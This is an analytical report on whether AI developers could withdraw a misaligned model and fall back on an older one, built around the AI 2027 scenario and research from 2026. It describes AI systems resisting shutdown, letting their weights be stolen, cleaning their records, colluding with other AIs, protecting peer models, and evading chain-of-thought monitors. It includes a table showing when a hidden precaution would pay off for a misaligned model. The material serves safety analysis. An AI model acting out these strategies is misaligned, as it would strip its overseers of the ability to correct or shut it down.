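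The most important reason to step back is self-interest. The owner of an adversarially misaligned model does not get the full benefit of its abilities, because the model may do poor work on purpose and may design successors that serve it instead of the company. Leaders who believe their model is misaligned in this way have little to gain from winning a race with it.

Suppose the leaders put the chance of disaster at 30% if they keep the model. They think that if they withdraw it, their rival has a 50% chance of winning the race, and that the rival's model is just as likely to cause a disaster. Ignoring any danger from the older model, the chance of disaster after a withdrawal is half of 30%, or 15%. When the two companies' models are equally dangerous, withdrawing is safer unless the rival is certain to win, in which case the risks are equal.

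The calculation changes if the leaders also think the rival's victory would be bad in itself. Suppose they consider a world run by the rival half as bad as a disaster, even if its AI behaves perfectly. Withdrawal then has an expected harm of 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 33% of a disaster, slightly more than the 30% from keeping the model. The members of OpenBrain's committee who vote to carry on may therefore doubt that Agent-4 is safe but think that losing to China would be terrible.

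This is why appeals to self-interest may fail between countries even if they succeed between companies. It is also why evidence about the rival's model would be so useful. A leader who learns that the rival's system is equally misaligned has much less reason to fear falling behind, or at least a better reason to seek a deal.

### Calls to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on all the leading companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed, according to The Indian Express. A few days earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also asked for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. At about the same time, OpenAI published an account of how it was using AI to speed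 up its research, as Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

METR was measuring Anthropic's acceleration when Amodei made his appeal for a slowdown. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports both, and the contrast is awkward for the company, but it doesn't prove bad faith. METR compared the past year with earlier years, so its estimate can't show whether Anthropic slowed down in the six weeks after Amodei's essay. An executive may also sincerely want everyone to slow down while believing that slowing down alone would be useless.

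Support for a joint slowdown is weak evidence that any one company would revert by itself. A company that finds misalignment in its model would normally have to revert alone, because only that company has a reason to withdraw the model, and its competitors can carry on with their own.

### Who could order a withdrawal

If a company would not step back voluntarily, a government might try to make it. The European Union has the most explicit legal power to do so. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a danger to the Union as a whole. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider.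 A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission would be able to check the company's claims about the model. Draft rules for its evaluations would let it demand access to the source code, the weights and the computers that host the model, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. Such powers would have helped the officials in RAND's European exercises, who had no independent way to check what their state-backed developer told them.

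Article 93 would probably still not apply to Agent-4. Under European Commission guidance, the rules on general-purpose models apply to providers that place models on the EU market, but OpenBrain uses Agent-4 only in-house. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. According to one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory passages at the front of the law), the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

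The Act could still be read to cover some internal deployment, unless the company built the model solely for scientific research. A company that uses a model to write the code behind its products, or to run security for its customers' data, is arguably using it for more than internal research. A court would have to settle the point. Even a successful order to withdraw a model from the European market would not stop a company from running it on American computers to design the next one.

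American authorities have no clear equivalent of Article 93. California's 2025 law on advanced AI covers internal use, but it requires companies to assess and report catastrophic risks and does not let the state order a model's withdrawal. The California lawsuit against OpenAI asks a judge to order safeguards, but a lawsuit is slower than an administrative order and depends on the facts of past incidents. In *AI 2027*, the President uses the Defense Production Act to strengthen OpenBrain, not to shut down its model.

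Officials can also bargain with a company that wants permission to sell a model, since the company risks being denied if it refuses their requests. Business Standard reports that the US government considered limiting foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but held back after the company added guardrails. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models widely only after weeks of talks with the government. Officials have the least leverage over models that a company doesn't intend to sell.

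The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary, so officials cannot use it to force a company to withdraw a misaligned model. Outside evaluators could still make it harder for an executive to dismiss a warning, because they would have seen it too. Amodei wants such evaluators embedded in the leading companies, and Altman has said he supports giving them employee-level access, KSL reports.

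### AI 2040 and the problem of rivals

*AI 2040: Plan A* is meant to remove the main reason for refusing to step back. If the United States and China have both agreed to slow down, and each can check that the other is complying, a developer can withdraw a dangerous model without giving a competitor the lead.

The plan begins with a temporary worldwide halt to training new models, while existing ones continue to run. Each country declares its AI computing facilities, and inspectors check that the declared chips aren't being used for training. After long negotiations, training resumes under a regime called "Total Research Transparency". Leading companies have to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. The weights stay secret, because a hidden project could use them to catch up quickly and criminals could remove the safeguards.

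This openness would help with a reversion. Foreign researchers could examine a suspicious design themselves instead of trusting the developer's account of it, and countries using the same design could agree to ban it together. But publishing algorithms also spreads a dangerous design to more places before anyone knows it is dangerous, so withdrawing it requires many more people to cooperate.

The plan includes a safeguard called "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the other side could most easily seize them. If the agreement collapses, each side is expected to destroy its own chips before the other can take them. The arrangement is meant partly to punish cheating and partly to let the world undo AI progress if something goes badly wrong.

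Destroying chips differs from reverting to an older model because it reduces the amount of AI that anyone can run, including older models. The published accounts of *AI 2040* describe no episode like the one at OpenBrain, in which a developer catches its newest model working against it and returns to an earlier one. The writers do worry that a harmful design could get through every safeguard, which they consider the most troubling way for their plan to fail.

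Readers have questioned whether anyone would adopt the plan. The writers expect strong opposition from the leading AI companies, whose executives they think will rationalise continuing to accumulate power. They argue that almost everyone else should prefer the plan to an uncontrolled race. China, for instance, starts out behind and would not expect to end up in charge. But the story assumes that the American government chooses wisely, so it can't show what would lead a government under pressure from those companies to do so.

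Another worry is that the race could restart faster than before if the treaty broke down, because *AI 2040* lets computing power grow during the slowdown and the data centres would still be intact. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's writers, accepts that building these data centres makes sense only if secret projects are a serious threat, inspections are reliable and the promise to destroy the chips is believable. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement would instead restrict computing power heavily and let algorithms improve slowly, which he thinks could gain 15 to 30 years.

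The writers also considered a complete and lasting halt, which they call Plan S. They say it might even be better than their own proposal, but they are unsure how long it would last. The START treaties on nuclear weapons fell apart after about thirty years, and the writers think that even a well-run ban on AI progress could plausibly collapse within a decade or so, followed by another race.

In a longer exchange under the announcement, a commenter argued that controlling data centres would not be enough, because researchers who are free to publish may discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wanted governments to restrict the spread of AI research, as they have long done for radar and nuclear weapons. One of the writers replied that the plan already tries to slow algorithmic progress, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge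 the risks. He was open to stricter rules if enough political support appeared. Another participant pointed out that if secrecy left only the American and Chinese governments knowing of such an algorithm, each could run it without the other's knowledge, and the agreement would depend on both being too frightened of it to try.

The same commenter wanted to ban all new models but would let people keep using those already in wide use, since that use had probably shown that they would not cause a loss of human control. A developer that replaced its newest model with a widely used older one could therefore satisfy even a very strict critic. Agent-3 would not qualify, because OpenBrain had kept it in-house.

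## Whether the misaligned model would let itself be withdrawn

In *AI 2027*, after the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain's staff still have to take power away from Agent-4, the model that guards their own network. They do so easily, and Agent-4 does little in response except invent more lies.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, asked why Agent-4 let the staff lock its shared memory without fighting back. Dai pointed out that Agent-4 knows the techniques for detecting its misalignment, so it could predict when they would expose it. It could also read the staff's discussions about it, because its security work includes watching network traffic. The AI Futures Project reprinted his question in a round-up of reactions a few weeks after the scenario's publication.

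### Kokotajlo's replies

Daniel Kokotajlo answered that this was a good objection. He had thought of it before publication and left the story unchanged because he saw several ways it could make sense.

One explanation was that Agent-4 might be superb at AI research but too poor at corporate politics to get the outcome it wanted. This is possible, but it fits the story badly. In *AI 2027*, the newspaper article that exposes Agent-4 cites tests showing "off-the-charts" abilities, including persuasion, and OpenBrain gave Agent-4 the security job because of its superhuman hacking. A model that good at hacking has ways to resist withdrawal that don't depend on persuading anyone.

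Kokotajlo added that if Agent-4 is good at politics, the race ending already depicts the result, and that readers could take Dai's point as a reason to find the slowdown ending less plausible. His reply explains why Agent-4 might win, but it concedes most of the objection and doesn't explain why Agent-4 resists so little when it loses.

He also hoped the committee would decide out of Agent-4's sight and lock the memory before anyone notified Agent-4, leaving it no time to react. Dai replied that the lock would need planning, coding and testing, and asked how staff could do that without the model in charge of cybersecurity noticing. The *New York Times* has also published the memo by the time of the vote, so Agent-4 almost certainly knows that people suspect it. Even a perfectly timed lock would not explain Agent-4's behavior afterward, when it is still running and has every reason to expect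 worse.

Kokotajlo's remaining reply, the strongest of them, was that trying to escape or hack the company while staff were still collecting evidence would be extremely risky for Agent-4. Dai countered that doing nothing is risky too, at least if the slowdown ending has a significant chance of happening, and that Agent-4 had quieter options. It could leave itself a hidden way back into the network, let a competitor steal its weights, or influence the company's politics, for instance by giving better advice to the faction that wanted to race.

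Kokotajlo agreed that these strategies were plausible but doubted that they were low-risk. He thought the hidden way back and the staged theft were probably riskier than the politics, which he had already counted against the slowdown ending. He admitted that none of them had come up in the team's games, and he called Dai's objection the best the team had received so far.

The disagreement about risk is over how likely Agent-4 thinks a withdrawal is. Suppose a secret precaution would give it a 50% chance of surviving a withdrawal, but it would certainly not survive if the precaution were discovered.

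| Agent-4's estimate of the chance of withdrawal | Chance of survival if it just waits | Chance of survival with an undiscovered precaution | The precaution pays if the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 95% | 5% |
| 40% | 60% | 80% | 25% |
| 80% | 20% | 60% | 67% |

Agent-4 therefore has good reason to be patient while it expects OpenBrain to keep trusting it, but much less once the memo is in the newspapers. A long investigation gives a misaligned model both a reason and the time to act. It would be safer to restrict a suspect model first and investigate afterward, as OpenBrain eventually does.

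The less worried people at OpenBrain argue that Agent-4 is "probably controlled" even if it is misaligned, because copies of Agent-3 read every line of code Agent-4 writes and it runs in secure data centres. But the monitors are much less intelligent than Agent-4, and Agent-4 itself helps secure the data centres.

### A story in which Agent-4 fights back

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which gives Agent-4 the foresight that Dai thought it should have had. Besides Agent-4's resistance, the main change from *AI 2027* is that two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, begin the year only a month behind OpenBrain. In smaller changes, alignment is slightly easier, the American government is somewhat more competent, and AI persuasion matters more. The scenario keeps the 2027 dates because changing too many things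 at once would have made the comparison hard to interpret.

The first model in this story to be withdrawn is withdrawn without trouble. A hospital network uses NeuroMorph's Neuro-2 to update its medication-dispensing software, and Neuro-2 removes a rarely used safety check to make the software faster. Four intensive care patients die. NeuroMorph's researchers find that Neuro-2 knew an overdose was possible and told nobody, and the company takes it off the market immediately. Neuro-2 was following a habit of putting speed first, which training had rewarded, and had no long-term plan that a withdrawal would disrupt.

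In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 sees a significant chance in September 2027 that OpenBrain will catch it, so it prepares. It could try to smuggle out its own weights, but then it would have few chips to run on, no excuse if caught and no powerful allies. Instead, it lets the next Chinese attempt to steal them succeed. The theft goes undetected, and DeepCent gives the copy to its own leading model, Deep-1, to study.

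Deep-1 is a retrained version of Agent-2, which China stole earlier in the year, and it is also misaligned. It secretly allies with Agent-4. The two mix their copies together throughout DeepCent's research so that neither can betray the other.

In October a whistleblower leaks OpenBrain's memo, as in *AI 2027*, and OpenBrain locks the shared memory. The President then orders Agent-4 and Elaris's Elara-3 to test each other's alignment, with the Department of Energy presiding. Officials isolate several copies of each model and give them the complete records of both. In a week the models run hundreds of tests that would have taken people months to devise. Elara-3, which is aligned, becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is working against its developer. But Agent-4 has already removed the most damaging evidence from its records, and it points out everything suspicious Elara-3 has ever done.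 Human scientists cannot tell for certain which model is right.

The official report says that if either model is adversarially misaligned, it can probably protect its goals from any further training, so retraining cannot be relied on to fix it. This helps persuade the White House that it cannot keep running an AI that is "more likely than not to be misaligned", and the President orders OpenBrain to terminate Agent-4. The order comes too late to matter much, because a copy is already running in China.

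DeepCent soon freezes its copy too, but keeps the weights. Before the freeze, Agent-4 sends itself to a handful of cloud providers and cryptocurrency farms. In November it spreads its weights across the internet and contacts the leaders of several dozen countries, telling them that America shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. The United States threatens sanctions against any government that hosts Agent-4, and offers 15% of its AI computing power, with access to Elara-3, to countries that accept inspections. More than a dozen refuse, including India, Brazil and Russia, and begin to use Agent-4 cautiously for minor tasks. As tensions rise, many host governments put it in charge of weapons.

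In December, Iran attacks an Elaris data centre, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if America keeps advancing its AI. Agent-4 and DeepCent's model, now called Deep-2, estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world, so they offer Elara-3 a deal. Deep-2 would get half of the resources in space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 the last quarter on behalf of America and its allies. Elara-3 reports the offer to the White House, which accepts. The public hears only about an arms control treaty. Humanity survives and eventually settles other galaxies, but with only a quarter of the resources it might have had.

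### Where the two stories part

The stories split in September, before the public has heard of Agent-4. After that, people do many of the same things in both, including shutting Agent-4 down in October.

| | Slowdown ending of *AI 2027* | *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-4's preparations | None that matter | Allows its own theft; cleans up its records |
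| Evidence at the shutdown | Proof, from contradictory lies | Disputed test results |
| Who orders the shutdown | OpenBrain, overseen by the committee | The President |
| What takes over | Agent-3, then Safer-1 | Elara-3 |
| Copies of Agent-4 that survive outside OpenBrain | None mentioned | In China at first, then worldwide |

In the slowdown ending, investigators expose Agent-4 by comparing its old statements, which are still on file. Agent-4 could have defeated this method with a few weeks of foresight. A developer that wanted to use it would need to keep records the model could not edit, starting before it had any reason for suspicion. It would also need to keep the weights out of the model's control from the start, because while Agent-4 guards its own weights, even a prompt and well-judged order to shut it down may achieve little.

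The alliance between the AIs is easier to doubt than the theft. In a response to *AI 2027*, Gatlen considers cooperation between AIs difficult and infeasible, and suspects that Agent-4 might hesitate to build Agent-5 because its successor might not share its goals. If Gatlen is right, Agent-4 took a bigger risk by going to DeepCent than the later scenario suggests, since Deep-1 could have studied it, copied its best ideas and deleted it.

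Commenters on the AI Futures Project's scenario found other weak points. One thought it overemphasized stolen weights. Another noticed that Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have to prove their strength to Elara-3 in order to bargain, while hiding the weapons that made them strong. A third doubted that the US government would ever destroy something so powerful. He expected the government to announce a shutdown but secretly keep Agent-4 as a weapon, so the public would wrongly believe it had been withdrawn.

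Kokotajlo finds the events a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he takes them seriously because similar things happen quite often in the team's games. The author says that the final deal could easily collapse, and that he let it hold in large part because the alternative was harder to model. These doubts mostly concern November and December. The part that matters for a reversion is the model's preparation before anyone moves against it, which requires only that the model can guess what its developer will do next.

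### Models that protect other models

Real models have not faced a reversion like OpenBrain's, but computer scientists at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses have tested how models behave when their work would get another model shut down. They published the results in spring 2026. According to *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the tested model works for a fictional AI company, where it has to either grade a second model's performance or manage the files on a server that stores that model's weights. Nobody asks it to protect anything, but it learns from documents it finds along the way about its past dealings with the second model and that doing the job properly will lead to that model's shutdown.

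All seven models tested tried to protect another model from shutdown at least some of the time. They were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and three Chinese models. Some inflated the other model's grades or changed settings to prevent the shutdown. Some copied its weights to another server, and some followed instructions only when they thought someone was watching.

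At the highest rates, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the other model's shutdown in 99.7% of trials when the two had a good history, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's weights in up to 97%. A bad history reduced this behaviour but did not end it. Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials when another model was present, compared with 1% when none was.

Unlike the other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the other model deserved an appeal. Anthropic tells its models that it will try to preserve the weights of those it retires, which may have led Haiku to see deletion as serious, but it does not tell them to protect one another. A company reverting to an older model could handle a refusal like Haiku's by giving the job to someone else, but it would not know to do so if a model secretly kept a copy and reported the job finished.

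The researchers do not know why the models did this. The possible explanations they mention are role-play, imitation of human behaviour in the training data, an aversion to harm that the models apply too broadly, and a real motive to preserve other models. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the newsletter of the centre behind the study, uses "peer-preservation" only as a label for the behaviour and makes no claim about consciousness or genuine intent. It also reports that others have replicated the results and found similar behaviour in new settings.

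Critics suspect that the experiment itself produced the behaviour, perhaps because the models could tell that the situation was artificial. The blog post *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For* relays this criticism from Axios and quotes a reply from Yujin Potter, one of the researchers: "We never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation."

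The fictional company in the experiment is called OpenBrain, which makes the role-play explanation more tempting. A model that had met *AI 2027*, or discussions of it, in its training data could take the name as a cue that it was in a story about scheming AIs. The name may have made no difference, and rerunning the experiment with a different one would be an easy way to find out. The researchers did try the weight-copying scenario inside Gemini CLI and OpenCode, tools that companies use to build agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still copied the weights frequently. However, using real tools does not necessarily make the story realistic.

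Role-play would not make the behaviour harmless, because a dangerous system copied to another server is just as real if the model was playing a part when it made the copy. But whether the model is role-playing does affect what it is likely to do next. A model that is acting out a story should stop when the prompt no longer resembles one, and it would not prepare in September for what might happen in October.

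### How much the tests show about shutdown

In other staged tests, models from several developers have evaded or sabotaged their own shutdown, sometimes by attempting blackmail, but how often they do so depends heavily on the wording of their instructions. In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind found that the risk fell to almost nothing once they removed language stressing the importance of the model's goal. They also said that businesses almost never use such language in their prompts. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley study, told Kahn that her team's prompts did not contain it either, so this finding does not explain her results.

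The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes a careful case against reading too much into these tests. He focuses on the one he considers most comprehensive. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and announced partway through that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time.

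A simple instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that this instruction overrode all others. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to carry out the shutdown. So most of the problem came from one model and from unclear instructions. Thorstad adds that this was a single task with nothing serious at stake, so it is poor evidence about models whose actions would lead to catastrophe.

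Thorstad's criticism of the tests is fair, but it applies less to *AI 2027*, where Agent-4 understands what OpenBrain wants and a clearer instruction would not change its behaviour. Tests that mostly measure confusion can't show whether a scheming model would resist or comply. Thorstad also sets a high bar by asking whether models would resist in situations that lead to human extinction or something comparably bad. A reversion could fail because of much milder resistance, such as a model hiding one copy of itself.

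Thorstad also examines the theoretical argument that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay switched on. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a version of it. In the simplest case, an agent values staying on at U and being off at P, and can interfere to lower the chance of a shutdown from g to f. Interfering raises its expected value by (g − f)(U − P), which is positive if the agent even slightly prefers to stay on.

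The proof assumes that the agent cares only about what happens after it tampers with the off switch, not about the tampering itself. Thorstad's example of a dog suggests how that assumption could fail. The dog would rather eat what it has found on a walk, but it drops it when asked. A model might likewise prefer to continue but still stop on request, if its training made it care about the request itself. Kokotajlo's reply about risk is another limit on the formula. If the tampering might be discovered and make a shutdown more likely, f could be higher than g, and the agent would do better to leave the switch alone.

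Thorstad also objects that an agent may have many goals at once. Staying in use may help with one goal and harm another, such as respecting what people want, so the argument works only with further assumptions about the whole set of goals. *AI 2027* supplies those assumptions in the goals it gives Agent-4. We don't know whether real training would produce such goals, and nothing found in 2026 shows that it has. Neither Mythos 5 nor Astra, for instance, is known to have prepared for its own replacement.

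Covert behaviour also seems uncommon in everyday use. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, cites a count by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. In 180,000 transcripts, it found 698 cases, or about 0.4%, of an AI going against its user's intentions or acting deceptively or covertly. This category is much wider than resistance to shutdown and would include plenty of ordinary disobedience. The count would also miss any behaviour that a model hid well enough.

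Sceptics can no longer argue as strongly that models lack the access they would need to resist withdrawal. OpenAI's models have broken into Hugging Face, and developers now let agents write their code and run experiments on their research computers. For now, the absence of stable, hidden aims is a better reason for calm than a lack of access.

### Who would carry out the reversion

To take half a million copies of Agent-4 out of service, OpenBrain would have to stop them, cancel their access to its systems, load Agent-3's weights, look for forgotten backups and go through the code that Agent-4 wrote. By that point in the story, AIs do nearly all of OpenBrain's coding, so the company would naturally give most of this work to AIs.

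If Agent-4 carried out the tasks needed to withdraw it, it would be supervising its own removal. Agent-3 is the obvious alternative, and *AI 2027* assumes that it would cooperate, since Agent-3 reports Agent-4's suspicious behaviour without hesitation. The Berkeley results cast some doubt on that assumption. The models in the study were most protective of models they had worked with successfully, and the AIs best qualified to remove a model from a company's systems are likely to have worked alongside it. Berkeley RDI also warns that an AI monitoring other AIs may become reluctant to flag failures or recommend a shutdown.

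Even a very low rate of disobedience could matter, because one surviving copy may be enough. Suppose a reversion involves 1,000 jobs in which an AI could secretly save the model being withdrawn, and the chance that it does so is 1 in 1,000 for each job. If the jobs are independent, the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the chance per job is 1 in 10,000, the chance that a copy survives is still about 10%.

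A developer could keep AIs out of the most sensitive steps. People and simple scripts can cut the power, cancel passwords and restore a stored file, if somebody has written the scripts and practised using them. Preparing and rehearsing the withdrawal of every new model before deploying it would also answer Dai's point about secrecy, because routine preparations would not warn a model that it in particular was under suspicion.

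Storing the withdrawn model instead of deleting it, and telling the AIs involved about this plan, might also help. It is unknown whether that would have changed the behaviour of the seven models. Explanations do seem to affect how models behave, at least when the models are not scheming. In the DeepMind follow-up that Thorstad describes, resistance also disappeared when the researchers told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by something more capable. In a reversion, the honest explanation would be that something less capable was taking over. Researchers could test how models respond to that by changing a sentence in the prompt.

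## Whether an older model is more transparent and safer

A company that withdraws its newest model has to rely on an older one, which could be safer in four ways. It may be weaker, and so able to do less harm if its goals are bad. People may have studied it for longer and know its faults. Its reasoning may be easier to read. Or it may be better aligned, with goals closer to the ones its developer intended. A model can have any of these advantages without the others.

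### Four kinds of safety

Agent-3 is weaker than Agent-4 and somewhat better aligned, since it isn't plotting against anyone. OpenBrain has also tested Agent-3 for months, but people cannot read its neuralese. People can follow Safer-1's reasoning, but the model is brand new, and its goals may be little better than Agent-4's.

A weaker model can still be dangerous. In *AI 2027*, outside testers find that Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and less capable version of Agent-3, could help amateurs design a biological weapon.

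Among real models, an older one can be easier to monitor but show more signs of misalignment. OpenAI used more than 13,000 tasks to measure how well its models could control their own chains of thought when told to. A high score is a bad sign, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. On reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the still older GPT-5.5 Thinking, Financial Express reports. By this measure, Sol is easier to monitor than Astra, but it set off about twice as many serious misalignment flags in simulated coding work.

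The older models did better on a different test, in which AISI checked whether models working in simulated computer networks would go beyond their assigned task and attack outsiders. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI tested it fewer times. Whether Sol counts as better aligned than Astra therefore depends on the work it will do.

| | Agent-3, compared with Agent-4 | Safer-1, compared with Agent-4 | GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with GPT-6 Astra |
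|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Better studied? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Easier to read? | Not for people | Yes | Yes |
| Better aligned? | Yes, but still misaligned | Perhaps not | Depends on the test |

Long study of a model is more useful if the model did not know it was being studied. In 96% of runs in one AISI test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A clean result from an older model that rarely suspected this is better evidence of how it will behave. But a good record covers only the jobs the model has done. If a company has used a model to write code and then puts it in charge of network security because the newer model is no longer available, months of good behaviour may be weak evidence of how it will act in the new job.

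### The argument for Safer-1

OpenBrain stakes its recovery on readability. Its reasons for trusting Safer-1 with research, despite knowing that the model is misaligned, come down to four premises:

1. Safer-1 has to reason in words to do hard work.
2. Those words reflect the reasoning that drives its actions.
3. Training has not taught it to make the words look good.
4. Someone reads the words and understands them.

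If all four are true, Safer-1 can't carry out a substantial plot without writing it down where its overseers will find it. They only need to be true for a few months. OpenBrain uses Safer-1 to develop Safer-2, which is readable and aligned. It then relies on Safer-2 to follow the thoughts of Safer-3, which people can no longer follow by themselves.

Researchers have made a similar case for real models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and AISI, called reasoning in human language a "unique opportunity" for safety. The paper recommended investing in monitoring that reasoning alongside other methods, because some misbehaviour would still go unnoticed and the opportunity might not last.

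### Hard work needs fewer words than it did

A model can do some reasoning internally before it answers, without writing any of it down. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 sets of test questions. Without a chain of thought, the best models correctly answered half of the questions that take people about three minutes. The length of questions that the best models could answer at this success rate had doubled roughly once a year. At the same rate, it would take more than seven years to reach questions that take a person a full working day.

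More recent results suggest a much faster rise. On 2 December 2026, AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a summary of tests it had run on models before their release. In one test, models solved maths problems without writing any working, and AISI rated each problem by how long a strong competition maths student would need. GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, whereas no earlier model had got beyond about six, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings. Going from six minutes to 40 takes 2.7 doublings, or nearly three years of progress at the pace Redwood Research measured. The two tests differ too much to compare their minutes directly, and AISI's jump comes from one model in one subject, but a developer would still be unwise to plan on the slower trend.

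*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, measures monitorability indirectly, by how well a model reasons without writing its reasoning down and how well it controls the words it does write. The study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the Russian business magazine Инк. Unwritten reasoning improved as the models' perplexity, a measure of their uncertainty about the next token in a text, fell after pretraining. Some changes to the models' architecture also improved it.

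This loss of readability can happen unintentionally, since developers want lower perplexity from pretraining. It can also happen without neuralese, because a model can keep writing in English while relying less and less on what it writes.

The first premise probably still holds for long projects. Designing a successor that secretly serves its predecessor is a far larger task than a 40-minute maths problem, and AISI considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour needs long reasoning. But some harmful acts need very little thought. Agent-4 sabotages only a small part of OpenBrain's safety research, and a model might be able to decide to spoil one experiment without writing anything about it.

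### Whether the words reflect the reasoning

In April 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions and looked at cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When the researchers then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often made up false justifications for those answers.

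These figures may make the written reasoning look less faithful than it is. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can influence the steps a model writes down even if the model never mentions the hint. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the original test counted as faithful by other measures.

Even a 25% rate may be enough to detect a bad habit. If a model reveals the habit in a quarter of the cases where it matters, someone who reads ten independent cases has a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of seeing it at least once. OpenBrain reads Safer-1's thoughts largely to detect such habits, because the safety team wants to know which goals the training has produced. The same rate would be poor protection against a single irreversible act. And if a model always leaves out one particular motive, the cases are not independent, and reading more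 of them won't reveal it.

Longer chains of thought are also easier to monitor, as Guan, Wang and colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Safer-1's chains of thought would presumably be long, since it works on long research tasks and cannot reason in neuralese.

### Whether training has taught the model to tidy its thoughts

The third premise looked strong in early 2026. In March, OpenAI found that 13 leading models had little control over what they wrote in their chains of thought. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell quickly with more training after pretraining and with longer thinking. Astra's score of 60.9% came only six months later. By November, OpenAI had reported that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. Further training can therefore increase or reduce this control, so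 a developer has to measure the effect for each new model.

AISI likewise found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The result applies only to models given explicit instructions, and AISI gave no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use.

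A model that can hide its reasoning will not necessarily do so. Инк reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors. OpenAI's agents have tried to alter the records of their own work, but they reasoned about it openly, and METR found no evidence that any model had successfully tampered with its reasoning. However, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes, describes the model as better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

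OpenBrain avoids rewarding Safer-1 for thoughts that look nice. Kokotajlo and Lifland suspect, in a note to the scenario, that this will not be enough once AIs approach superhuman skill at AI research, but they expect researchers to have explored stronger techniques by 2027. OpenBrain makes the problem worse by taking a shortcut and enlisting Agent-4 to help train Safer-1. If that help includes writing training text, Safer-1 could learn to control what its reasoning reveals from the model it is replacing. The programs that paraphrase Safer-1's thoughts would not solve this, because they cannot restore a thought the model left out.

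### Who reads the reasoning

People could read only a small fraction of what Safer-1 writes, so other AIs would have to do most of the reading. For Agent-4, *AI 2027* estimates in a note that OpenBrain could check a tenth of the model's work if it used 1% of its computing power on monitoring, with a monitor that took a tenth as much computing power to run as Agent-4.

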